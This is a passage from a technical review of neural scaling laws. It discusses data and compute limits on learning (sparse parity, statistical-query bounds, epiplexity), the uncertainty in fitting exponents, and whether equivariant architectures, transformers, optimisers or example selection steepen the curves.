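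Even in these models, networks don't always match the limit. For hidden functions whose signal is harder to extract, the best algorithm in a broad class of efficient algorithms can have only half the exponent, while Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues expect the limit on data to stay the same. Such a gap would come from a limit on computation.

### A bound from the other side

Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, derive an upper bound on the lowest achievable error. The bound guarantees that an ideal learner can do at least this well, but it is not a floor, because it doesn't establish how much better a learner could do.

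The yes-or-no labels in their data come from an infinitely wide teacher network in which about K hidden units have a substantial influence. The learner is a network of limited width. They divide its loss into four parts: the irreducible loss, the loss from the network being too small to represent the teacher, the loss from having too few examples, and the loss from using the examples imperfectly. They have no tools for analysing the last part, so they set it to zero by assuming perfect Bayesian inference.

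The bound on the third part again comes from counting information. Over t examples, a perfect Bayesian learner's total extra loss while learning a network is at most the information needed to specify that network. If the expected loss never rises as data accumulate, the extra loss on the latest example is at most this amount divided by t. For a teacher with d inputs, the third part is about K·d/t, apart from logarithms. The second part is at most 3(K + 1) divided by the network's width.

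If compute C is the number of parameters times the number of examples, the sum of these two bounds is lowest when parameters and data grow roughly in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. The sum then falls about as C^(-1/2), much faster than under the one-sixth law for language models. The problem here is much simpler than language and the learner is ideal, so this difference doesn't show that language models are inefficient.

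Jeon and Van Roy also trained networks with Adam on up to about 150,000 examples from such teachers. At the larger budgets, the best network size grew roughly in proportion to the amount of data. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) finds the same proportional relationship, up to logarithmic factors, for another infinitely wide teacher. These results support the balance between parameters and data, but they provide no evidence that any network is near a limit, since the true minimum could lie well below the bound and fall faster.

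### Prior knowledge and natural text

Some prior knowledge lowers the limit without changing its long-run slope. Suppose β is 1 and Nguyen and Barbier's student is given the 1,000 strongest directions before training. At n/d = 10,000, its error is then of order 0.001 instead of 0.01. More data hardly help until n/d reaches about a million, when the next directions become learnable. From there, its error curve gradually merges with that of a student that started without help. If the student were instead given a short formula that generated all the directions, it would need data only to estimate the formula's few unknown values, and the slow power law would disappear.

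A learner can also get a useful starting point from another model. In *Black-Box Assisted Regression*, the learner begins with an existing predictor whose error is at most about δ. The usual smoothness rate applies when δ is large, but when δ is small enough, the lower bound is only of order δ², and the learner can be that accurate from the start.

This makes it hard to define a limit for language. A learner that already knows English, or has a good theory of how people write, faces a lower limit than one that starts with random weights. To calculate a Bayes-optimal error for text, someone would have to specify every process that might have produced it and how probable each is. Researchers know this in the teacher problems because they created the data.

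Nobody has derived a limit for natural text from verified properties of the text. Dębowski's bound comes closest, but it depends on Hilberg's hypothesis and on an uncertain estimate of its exponent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts curves for GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on real text, not a limit that applies to every learner.

The shape of a learning curve can't fill this gap, because *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) points out that similar curves can result from too few examples, a model that is too restricted or incomplete training. The solvable models make the limit view more credible, since they show that a limit on data can be a power law and that networks can share its exponent. They support the data view at least as much, because the assumed ranking of features sets the exponent. To extend the result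 to language, researchers would need to measure how quickly the importance of features falls in real text, and to show that learning the important ones does little to help with learning the rest.

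## How much computation any learner needs

Nguyen and Barbier's calculation puts no limit on the Bayes-optimal student's computation, but real learners can only do so much. As in the planted clique problem, data can contain an answer that every known method takes too long to find, so a limit on computation can be far stricter than the limit on data.

### Sparse parity

The standard example is the sparse parity problem. Each input is a string of 50 random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in 10 fixed positions is odd or even. The learner has to find those 10 positions.

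There are about 10.3 billion ways to choose 10 positions out of 50. Any wrong choice gives the right label on exactly half of all inputs, so each noise-free example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 40 examples, the expected number of wrong choices left is about 0.01, so the correct choice is almost always the only one left.

Finding the ten positions that determine the parity is hard because a learner's accuracy doesn't improve until it has all of them. If it has nine right, the missing bit still flips the parity half the time, so its predictions are right only half the time, no better than with a completely wrong guess.

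A fast computer could try all 10.3 billion candidates, but the work grows quickly. With 100 input bits instead of 50, the number of candidates rises about 1,700-fold, while the minimum number of examples rises only from about 34 to 44. In general, for k relevant bits out of n, the data requirement grows as k log n and the number of candidates grows as n^k. (This describes growth in n when k is fixed. The figure 50^10 is itself about 10^17, far more than the number of candidates, mainly because it counts every ordering of the same ten positions.)

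### Learning from averages

Many learning methods use examples only through averages. The statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, represents such methods. The learner chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives only the function's average, to within some tolerance τ. In practice, estimating an average that accurately takes about 1/τ² examples.

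Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain why parity is hard for these methods. Different parities are uncorrelated, so any one query can have a noticeable correlation with at most about 1/τ² of them, where τ is the query's tolerance. The answer could be the same for all the other candidates, so the query doesn't distinguish between them. With about 10 billion candidates and a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most about 10,000, so the learner needs about a million queries. If each query averages over 10,000 examples, the total work is about 10 billion evaluations, or roughly one per candidate. A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries but increases the work per query by the same factor.

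Gradient descent is normally subject to this bound, whatever the architecture, because each update averages a gradient over a batch of examples. It can solve parities that the bound would otherwise rule out if the gradients are precise enough and the network is chosen in a very particular way, but ordinary training meets neither condition.

### How close networks came

Barak and Edelman, who also wrote the essay proposing fundamental scaling laws for AI, tested with their colleagues whether ordinary networks could get near this bound. Their main experiments used 10, 20 or 30 input bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. They trained two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single units with a zigzag or sinusoidal response, and networks that multiplied several weighted sums together. Every tested combination of network design, batch size, starting weights and loss function had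 at least one learning rate at which 5 or more of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Small transformers also learned the task, but only with the Adam optimiser and batches of at least 16 examples.

The number of steps grew as a power of n, and the power was roughly proportional to k. Barak and colleagues place gradient descent near the computational limit because its training time depended on k in much the same way as the statistical query bound. This was true even though nothing in the networks favoured functions of a few bits, and a random search through their weights would have taken time exponential in n. The match was only approximate, since the power increased for larger n in finer tests with up to 40 bits and 8 relevant positions.

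The loss usually stayed flat for most of training and then dropped suddenly, but the networks were not searching at random. In a million runs of one setup, none finished almost immediately, though some would have if they had been searching at random. The weights for the relevant positions also grew steadily while the loss was still flat. For one type of unit, Barak and colleagues proved that the first gradient is larger at the relevant positions by an amount of order n^(-(k-1)/2). Detecting a difference of size δ in an average takes about 1/δ² examples, so finding the relevant positions this way takes about n^(k-1) examples.

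A later paper, *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), showed that a version of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient component matches the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. A two-layer network trained this way needs about k log n steps, with roughly n^(k-1) examples in each batch. Each example's gradient supplies about n numbers, so the total number of queries is of order n^k, the same as in the lower bound. The proof in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* needed about n^(k+1) examples.

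Most of Barak and colleagues' networks saw fresh examples at every step, so they used far more data than parity requires. With many passes and weight decay, the networks also learned from fixed training sets much smaller than n^k, though they first memorised the training examples and only much later became accurate on new ones. In single-pass training, which is also usual for language models, a plot of accuracy against the number of examples can therefore make a shortage of computation look like a shortage of data.

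### A method outside the family

Without noise, Gaussian elimination can solve sparse parity. Each of the 50 positions has an unknown that is 1 if the position is relevant and 0 if not. Each example gives an equation, because its label determines whether the unknowns at the positions where the input has a one add up to an odd or an even number. About 60 examples almost certainly contain 50 independent equations. Gaussian elimination adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time, and solves them in about 50^3, or 125,000, steps. That is about 80,000 times fewer than the number of candidate sets of ten positions, even though the method doesn't use the fact that only ten positions matter.

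This shows that similar curves need not reflect a universal limit. Barak and colleagues' networks differed widely in design, but their training times all grew as powers of n that increased with k, and a theorem showed that no architecture could help much. The curves reflected a limit on learning from averages, but someone who studied only these networks could easily have mistaken it for a limit on all learning. Today's language models also learn from averaged gradients, so a similar limit could explain why their curves resemble one another.

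Parity is not a model of language, though. These power laws relate training time to problem size, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute. The loss on a single parity task plateaus and then drops, but the losses on many such tasks of different difficulty might add up to a smooth curve. Barak and colleagues leave open how much real tasks involve this kind of search.

Noise removes the shortcut. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a set of 50 equations is entirely correct only about once in 1.8 million draws, and one wrong equation usually spoils the solution. Drawing new sets until one works would take over 200 billion steps. With 100 input bits, it would take about 3 × 10^18 steps, far more than trying every candidate. The minimum amount of data grows much less, from about 34 examples to about 180, because each example now provides at most 0.19 bits about the answer instead of 1.

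Researchers believe that any algorithm for learning noisy sparse parities needs a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to k. Michael Alekhnovich explicitly conjectured in 2003 that such problems are hard, and cryptographers have since based several encryption schemes on that assumption. Gradient descent tolerates a constant rate of noise, so this kind of growth may be roughly the best it can achieve on the noisy problem, even though it takes far more steps than necessary on the noise-free one. However, the conjecture doesn't specify the constant in the exponent, so a method that took n^(k/2) steps would be consistent with it and still far faster than one that took n^k.

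Text is noisy too, since writers' choices are partly unpredictable. This makes it less likely that some exact algebraic method could learn language with little computation, which modestly supports the idea of a common limit on computation.

### Why proofs for all algorithms are missing

Proofs of limits on data work by counting information. Nobody has an equally powerful way to count the computational steps a learner needs, and a proof of a limit on computation would have to rule out algorithms that nobody has invented.

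The difficulty is closely related to whether P equals NP. Loosely, NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P contains those that are quick to solve. Finding a short program that fits a set of examples is in NP, because running a proposed program on the examples shows whether it fits. Mathematicians have not proved that NP contains any problem that can't be solved quickly.

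*Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) shows that if NP problems were easy on average, an algorithm could learn any efficiently computable yes-or-no function in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. The algorithm would need on the order of (s + a)/ε² examples, where s is the number of bits needed to describe the function, a is the number needed to describe the source of the inputs, and ε is the permitted excess error. This would hold even with randomly flipped labels. When the source has a short description, no learner can generally succeed with fewer noisy examples, except by a constant factor.

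If NP were easy on average, efficient learners could come close to the data limit on all these problems, including noisy parity. A proof that one of these problems takes every learner more than polynomial time would therefore also prove that NP is hard on average. That is a stronger statement than P ≠ NP, which remains unproved after decades of work.

Researchers therefore prove weaker results. Some apply only to a restricted class of algorithms, as the statistical query bound does. Others assume that a particular problem is hard and show that a fast learner could be used to solve it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cite a result of the second kind by Berthet and Rigollet about detecting a direction of unusually high variance that involves only a few of the measured quantities. If certain problems are hard on average, any polynomial-time method needs more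 data for this task than a method with unlimited computation would.

Proofs without such assumptions exist for learners with limited memory. As Finzi and colleagues recount, Ran Raz proved that a learner needs exponentially many random examples to learn parities over n positions if its memory grows more slowly than the square of n. Gaussian elimination stores about n equations of n bits each, or 2,500 bits for 50 positions, which is just enough memory to avoid that requirement.

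Most conditional results would also be too coarse to settle the argument about scaling laws, because they only separate polynomial time from anything slower. Halving the reducible loss could take 8 times the compute or 64 times, depending on the exponent, and both are polynomial. A bound would have to identify the exponent to explain an observed slope.

### Universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal search that works on any problem whose solutions are quick to check. It runs every possible program at once, giving a program of b bits about 2^(-b) of the available steps, and checks whatever the programs produce. If some program of b bits solves the problem in t steps, universal search solves it in about 2^b × t steps, plus the time spent on checking. Because the factor 2^b doesn't depend on the size of the problem, universal search is as fast as the best program up to a constant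 factor, and in that sense optimal. To use it for learning, one could search for a predictor below a certain size that reaches a target loss on the training data.

Optimality up to a constant factor is useless in practice when the constant is this large. If the best program has 1,000 bits, which is short for a useful program, the factor is about 10^301. A machine that had performed 10^18 steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. Measured gains in compute efficiency are also constant factors, often much less than a thousand, so we can't infer from optimality up to a factor of 10^301 how much room for improvement is left.

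We also can't learn from universal search how steep the best curve is. If some program can solve noisy sparse parity in n^3 steps, then universal search already does so too, up to a constant factor, but nobody can tell from its description whether such a program exists.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues take a different approach and build the limit on computation into the definition of information. They consider programs that can assign a probability to any possible dataset, and also generate datasets, within T steps. Any such program gives a way to describe data in two parts: the program P itself, which has a length of |P| bits, and the data X encoded with the program's probabilities, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits. Let P* be the program with the smallest expected total. Then

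S_T = |P*| and H_T = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T, the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), measures the structure an observer with T steps can find in the data. H_T, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

A record of fair coin tosses has a large H_T and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any longer one. One endlessly repeated sentence has little of either. The time limit matters for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so for that observer the string contains no more information than the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers H_T is nearly the full length of the string and the epiplexity is nearly constant. A polynomial-time learner would stay at a loss of about 0.69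 nats per bit, although one with unlimited time could soon predict every bit. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which is also unproved.

Their experiments with cellular automata show the difference. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 updates, using three rules that are about equally simple to write down. Under rule 15, the models learned the task almost immediately. Under rule 30, the loss never improved. Under rule 54, it fell slowly as training continued, which indicates high epiplexity.

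With enough compute, a model that worked through rule 54's intermediate rows suddenly did better than one that predicted the final row directly. The measured epiplexity also dropped, probably because the model had found the short underlying rule. The amount of structure the data seem to contain therefore depends on the observer's compute budget, and can decrease as that budget grows.

This makes epiplexity an attractive starting point for defining a limit on all learners. One could divide H_T by the number of tokens and ask how fast the result falls as T grows. Finzi and colleagues suggest that treating information and computation as the basic resources might explain why scaling exponents depend only weakly on the architecture and optimiser, but they leave this to future work.

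The formal definition limits how long the best program takes to run, but not how long it takes to find that program. For one fixed sparse parity, the best program lists the ten positions, which takes about 34 bits, and then computes each label in a few steps. By this measure the problem is trivial, even though a learner that relies on averages needs around 10 billion evaluations. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the structure available to a bounded observer and the process of acquiring it. Finzi and colleagues, however, want a single limit to cover both training and use, and their practical estimates count the compute for both.

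Those estimates have a different weakness because they depend on neural networks. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train networks and measure the area between the loss curve and the final loss. (A more rigorous version, which takes 2 to 10 times as long, trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the differences between their predictions.) A network that learns slowly has a larger area, so its inefficiency can look like structure in the data. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the model size and training settings that give the shortest total description, but they choose only among networks trained in the usual way.

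For large datasets, they calculate the area from published scaling laws. If the data term is B/D^b, the area after D tokens is B × b/(1 − b) × D^(1−b). With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and a network of unlimited size, a trillion tokens would contain about 100 billion bits of structure, or 12.6 gigabytes. A learner that discarded nine in ten examples but had the same exponent would give an estimate 1.9 times as large for the same text. Since b is an input to this calculation, the result can't explain it. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) also starts from fitted scaling laws and uses them to forecast which training data will add the most epiplexity.

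The theory doesn't yet yield a power law. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. They note that this lower bound is far below the power-law growth they estimate for natural data.

A closer match to the proposed limit would treat everything the learner has to discover as random. In the parity problem, the ten positions would be drawn anew for each dataset, so no program could list them in advance, and each would have to find them from the examples within its T steps. The lowest average loss that any program could reach in T steps would then be a counterpart of Bayes-optimal error for learners with limited computation. Calculating this loss for language would meet the same obstacle as calculating Bayes-optimal error,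 and would also require proving that no program could predict text better in the same time.

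## Whether a better method can change the exponent

No one has derived the exponent of a limit on learning from natural text, for either data or compute. The most direct test available is to see whether a new method makes the curve steeper on the same data. If it does, and the steeper slope persists as scale grows, the old slope was not the limit's slope.

Researchers have reported steeper curves after changing the architecture, the training procedure or the choice of examples. A learning limit holds for a given source of data and a given amount of prior knowledge, so these results don't all bear on it in the same way. A network with a law of physics built in knows more before training starts, so it faces a lower limit. Discarding uninformative examples changes the data distribution. Only an improvement with the same examples and the same prior knowledge shows directly that the old slope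 was not a limit.

### Telling a steeper curve from a lower one

Suppose two methods have the same reducible loss at some compute budget, and their compute exponents are 1/6 and 1/5. After a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the first method has 21.5% of its original reducible loss left and the second has 15.8%. The first method would need about 63,000 times the original compute to reach 15.8%, so the larger exponent reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 6.3.

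That multiplier grows as the fifth root of compute, reaching 1.6 after a tenfold increase, 2.5 after a hundredfold increase and 4.0 after a thousandfold increase. An experimenter who tested only models between a thousandfold and a ten-thousandfold increase would measure multipliers between 4.0 and 6.3, and could reasonably report a constant advantage of about five. But the advantage would keep growing with compute, because halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute with the first method and 32 times with the second.

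In practice the comparison is harder because nobody knows the irreducible loss. Suppose the reducible loss starts at 0.5 nats and falls with an exponent of 1/5. A curve with an exponent of 1/6 and an irreducible loss 0.036 nats lower can match it at both ends of the 10,000-fold range, and the two never differ by more than about 0.015 nats in between. An error of 0.036 nats in the irreducible loss is easy to make, since two estimates of it from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs differ by 0.13 nats.

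Those two estimates come from the original fit and a later reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues, who recovered the data by reading points off a figure in the original paper. They found that the published formula fitted these points poorly. The published confidence intervals were also so narrow that Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed over 600,000 training runs to justify them, but they had only a few hundred. The new fit raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent from 0.28 to about 0.37.

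The refit roughly halves the data term for a model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, from 0.163 to 0.075 nats. It also raises the compute exponent from 0.154 to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90. Nothing about the networks or the text had changed. If a new architecture had raised the exponent by this much, it would have been an important discovery. (Liu and Gore's fixed exponents of one third also fit these runs closely.)

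An exponent that fits existing results well may still predict results at larger scales badly. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) trained an image transformer and measured its error on a new classification task after it had seen ten labelled examples of each class. They fitted the usual formula, a power law plus a floor, to results from up to 500 million training images. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 gave largely overlapping curves. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 best predicted the error between one and two billion images. Halving the error above the floor would take 18 times the data with an exponent of 0.24 and 5.7 times with 0.40.

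One source of trouble is the start of the curve, where a learner does little better than guessing. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed this on an artificial problem where the lowest possible error is known. A simple classifier sorts points in 100 dimensions, and a fifth of the labels are wrong. The error stays near the guessing level at first, then falls quickly, and only later follows a power law. Fitting the usual formula gives the right curve only if the experimenter leaves out everything before the power law begins.

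They proposed a formula that allows for the early plateau:

(ε − ε∞)/(ε0 − ε)^α = βx^(-c)

Here ε is the error after x examples, ε0 is the error from guessing, ε∞ is the floor and c is the exponent. If α is zero, this is the usual formula. The new formula made the best predictions on more than 70% of the image tasks, and it gave steeper exponents than the usual formula for the same networks. For language models too, the exponent depended on the formula. The two formulas that subtract a floor gave exponents near one third, while a pure power law gave much smaller ones.

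Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, drop the assumption that a curve has a single exponent. Their formula joins several straight segments on logarithmic axes with smooth bends. For one resource x and one bend towards a steeper slope, its central part is

y = a + b·x^(-c0)·(1 + (x^c1/d)^(1/f))^(-f)

The exponent is c0 well before the bend and c0 + c1 well after it. The constant d sets where the bend occurs, and f sets how gradual it is. The full version covers model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate together. Caballero and colleagues judge the formula on points held out from the fit. A close fit alone would be weak evidence, because such a flexible formula can fit almost anything. They report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than the formula Hoffmann and colleagues used.

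If bends are common, a steeper slope over a short range might not continue beyond it. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, warn that the power-law form itself may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. A reported change of slope is therefore convincing only if it is large compared with these uncertainties about the curve's shape or holds over a long range.

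### Networks that respect rotations

Some of the largest reported changes in the exponent come from networks that predict the forces between atoms, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Their inputs are the types and positions of the atoms in a molecule, and their outputs are its energy and the force on each atom. If the molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A network is called equivariant if its design ensures that its outputs transform correctly whenever its inputs do, so it doesn't have to learn this from examples.

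Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021) found an early sign that such designs might change the slope. In *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*, they introduced a network called NequIP and trained versions of it on 10 to 1,000 configurations of water. One version used only internal features that stay the same under rotation, and the others also used features that rotate with the molecule, such as directions. The versions with directional features had a steeper learning curve. More elaborate directional features lowered the curve further without changing its slope.

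Both kinds of network respected rotational symmetry exactly, because NequIP computes forces from the gradient of an energy that doesn't change under rotation. The experiment therefore changed how the network represented geometry while keeping the symmetry fixed. This is fairly good evidence against treating the first slope as a limit, though the experiment covered only very small datasets, over a hundredfold range of sizes.

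Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, made a much larger comparison. They trained four message-passing designs on 34 million molecular structures, with one pass over the data. In a message-passing design, the network repeatedly updates each atom's features using information from nearby atoms. The unconstrained design had no built-in rotational symmetry. EGNN used ordinary vectors as well as plain numbers. GemNet-OC used distances and angles among up to four atoms at a time. eSEN used higher-order features, which can describe more complicated arrangements of directions than a single vector can.

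| Design | Data exponent | Size exponent | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

With a hundred times more compute, the unconstrained network's loss falls by a factor of 1.9 and eSEN's by a factor of 6.4. The gap between exponents of one sixth and one fifth is much smaller. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also estimated the compute exponents from the data and size exponents, and the 95% intervals for the four designs don't overlap. The slopes still differed when the researchers measured training time in hours instead of counting operations, which matters because equivariant networks often use the hardware less efficiently.

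Irreducible loss is a smaller worry here than for text, because the right answers come from a physical calculation rather than a writer's partly unpredictable choices. The fitted irreducible loss is also near zero for every design. If all four designs shared a small irreducible loss, subtracting it would steepen eSEN's curve the most, since eSEN reaches the lowest losses, and the gap in slope would grow.

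Uneven tuning could explain part of the gap. For the first three designs, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose the main settings using models of about a million parameters. They then enlarged the models only by adding width, keeping depth and batch size fixed and scaling the learning rate by a standard rule. For eSEN, they took settings from earlier papers. If the small-scale settings worked poorly for larger unconstrained networks, the measured slope would be too shallow. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out ordinary transformers, which were unstable when scaled up on this task.

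### More knowledge, or a better learner

The unconstrained network's slope seems unlikely to be the limit for learners that don't know about rotations. It could be if the equivariant networks faced a lower limit because they had more prior knowledge, which is the simplest reading of the results. But the symmetry is so short to state that a learner that merely counted it among a million possible regularities would need only about 20 bits of evidence to single it out. That learner would then be as well informed as one that knew the symmetry from the start.

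Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network the same fact through its training data. They added five randomly rotated copies of each molecule, with the forces rotated to match. The data exponent rose slightly and the size exponent fell, but the compute exponent stayed the same. The curve as a whole got worse because each molecule now took six times the computation.

In another test, they used only 1% of the data and repeated it 100 times. Without rotated copies, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and its power law broke down. Adding the copies restored its earlier compute exponent of about 0.14. eSEN kept its steeper slope under the same conditions, and its lead over the unconstrained network grew with compute.

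So a network can receive plenty of evidence of the symmetry and still improve slowly. The shallow slope seems specific to that network rather than common to every learner with the same information. But the designs differed in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC has angles built in, which are the kind of quantity chemists already know to matter. Raising the highest order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 also improved the compute exponent without changing the model's symmetry.

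The size of the effect is also hard to explain by symmetry alone. In some theories, the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions in which the data vary. The molecules in this dataset have about 27 atoms on average, so about 81 coordinates, and rotations account for only three of them. Removing those three would raise the exponent by about 4%, but eSEN's data exponent is more than twice the unconstrained network's. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry may do more than reduce the dimension, and leave the explanation to future work.

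A second experiment found no measurable change in the compute exponent. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained a standard transformer and an equivariant one to predict how rigid objects move as they fall and collide. Over budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, the compute exponents were 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, which agree within the error. The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every budget.

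With exponents this small, halving the loss is equivalent to using 13 to 19 times as much compute. Compute here is measured in idealised operations, so the practical advantage may be much smaller. Brehmer and colleagues found that models with the same operation count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, and their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently.

The compute exponent barely changed with equivariance, but its two components changed a lot. The exponent for training length rose from 0.379 to 0.734, while the exponent for model size fell from 0.909 to 0.348. These changes nearly cancel when each compute budget is split well between model size and training length. Varying only one of the two would have shown a large change in the exponent, so a claim about "the exponent" has to specify whether it is for training length, model size or compute.

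Brehmer and colleagues chose the two transformers to be as alike as possible, and both already had some structure built in, such as keeping each object rigid. The force-field networks differed from one another in many more ways. The experiments suggest that symmetry by itself mostly lowers the curve and that richer geometric features steepen it. This reading is tentative because the experiments also used different tasks and kinds of network.

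The force-field result is most similar to that of the convolutional networks on Cagnetta and colleagues' artificial grammar, where a built-in assumption that matched the data also doubled the exponent. Both results show that a slope shared by many general-purpose networks can be far from the best possible. They don't show that anyone could find the corresponding assumptions for text, and English has no known counterpart to the symmetry of physical space.

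### LSTMs and transformers on the same text

The comparison by Gundlach and colleagues is more relevant to language because they changed the learner and kept the text the same. Their transformers had a steeper compute-optimal curve than their LSTMs, so the transformers' advantage grew with compute. A transformer has no more knowledge of English built in than an LSTM, and if anything it assumes less, since it has no fixed-size memory.

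This is good evidence that the LSTM's slope was not a limit on learning from text, but it doesn't show the same about the transformer's slope. Gundlach and colleagues also tested many later refinements and found that most hardly changed the exponent, as one would expect if the transformer had removed the LSTM's main weakness and the refinements had only reduced waste.

They use the difference in slope to explain why small-scale tests account for so little of the estimated past progress. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms raised compute efficiency by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, but the gains from the individual improvements they tested at small scale multiplied to less than 10. When they let the transformer's advantage grow with compute, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

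That figure relies on extrapolating the curves of models with under 30 million parameters to the largest training runs, so a small error in an exponent can change it a great deal. In the earlier example, exponents of 1/6 and 1/5 give a multiplier of about 16 after a millionfold rise in compute. If the steeper exponent were 0.21 instead of 0.20, the multiplier would be about 36. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence for a difference in slope is therefore much stronger than their evidence for its total effect.

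### Changing how the network learns

Changes to training are the cleanest test, because the architecture and the examples can stay the same. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) studied one such change in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*. As Lavie and colleagues explain, a very wide network can train in two ways, depending on how its starting weights and learning rate relate to its width. In the "lazy" regime, the weights barely change and the network only learns to combine the features it started with, while in the "rich" regime the features adapt to the task.

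In Bordelon and colleagues' solvable model, the loss of a lazy network, whose features stay fixed, falls with training time as t^(-β), where β depends on how well the starting features suit the task. On easy tasks, where β is 1 or more, letting the features adapt doesn't change the exponent. On hard tasks, where β is below 1, it raises the exponent to 2β/(1 + β). An exponent of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and one of 0.1 becomes 0.18, so the exponent nearly doubles on the hardest tasks, where the starting features are poorest. Experiments with small networks on artificial functions and images supported this distinction between hard and easy tasks.

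Only the learner changes here, so the slope in the lazy regime cannot have been a limit on those tasks. The result explains why theories of networks with fixed features may predict slopes that are too shallow. But language models already learn their own features, and the result gives no reason to expect another doubling from networks already in the rich regime.

The optimiser can also change the exponent. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) examines momentum, which makes each update depend on earlier updates as well as on the current gradient. On a simple bowl-shaped loss without noise, t steps of gradient descent learn the directions whose curvature is above about 1/t, while t steps with well-chosen momentum can learn those with curvature above about 1/t². If curvature falls as a power law from one direction to the next, learning these extra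 directions doubles the exponent.

Real training is noisy because each step uses only a small batch of examples, and strong momentum amplifies the noise. Ferbach and colleagues found that ordinary momentum, with fixed settings, has the same exponents as plain stochastic gradient descent. Their method adjusts the momentum to the size of the model and the complexity of the data, and it improved the exponents across a broad range of problems in a solvable model. LSTMs trained on text also had a steeper curve with this method than with plain gradient descent.

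These problems use a fresh batch at every step, so a curve that is steeper in steps is also steeper in examples. The slope of plain gradient descent was therefore not a limit set by data or computation in these problems. For language models, the relevant comparison is with Adam and its successors, which developers already use. Most of the evidence there is of constant-factor gains, such as Muon's over AdamW.

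### Choosing the examples

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) argued that choosing well which training examples to keep could replace the power law with exponential improvement. The learner gains little from most examples in a large random sample, because it would already have got them right.

Learning a threshold on a line shows how much selecting examples can help. Suppose a thousand random points between 0 and 1 are each labelled as above or below the threshold. The nearest point on each side is typically about a thousandth away from the threshold, and those two points locate it as well as all thousand do. The error is therefore very small for a learner that trains on only two examples, but finding those two took a thousand labels, and the error still falls only as 1/n, where n is the number of labels.

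Sorscher and colleagues analyzed a less trivial case, in which a linear classifier learns from a teacher of the same kind. They found that it is better to keep the examples nearest the teacher's decision boundary when data are plentiful, and the easy examples far from it when data are scarce. The error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, but only if the share discarded grows with the original pool. If that share is fixed, or the ranking of examples is imperfect, the curve eventually returns to a power law.

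Their image classifiers also improved faster than a power law over the ranges they tested. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, most existing ranking methods worked poorly, and the best needed a lot of compute and a label for every image. Sorscher and colleagues developed a method that did about as well as the best with less compute and no labels.

Selecting examples by rank does not break a limit for fixed data, because the kept examples follow a different distribution from the original pool and the ranking uses information from outside the kept set. Selection can still be very useful in practice, since training on fewer examples saves compute. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) trained language models on web text filtered using another model's predictions. Some models did better with 30% of the text than with all of it, but this gain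 at a given scale is not evidence of a steeper curve.

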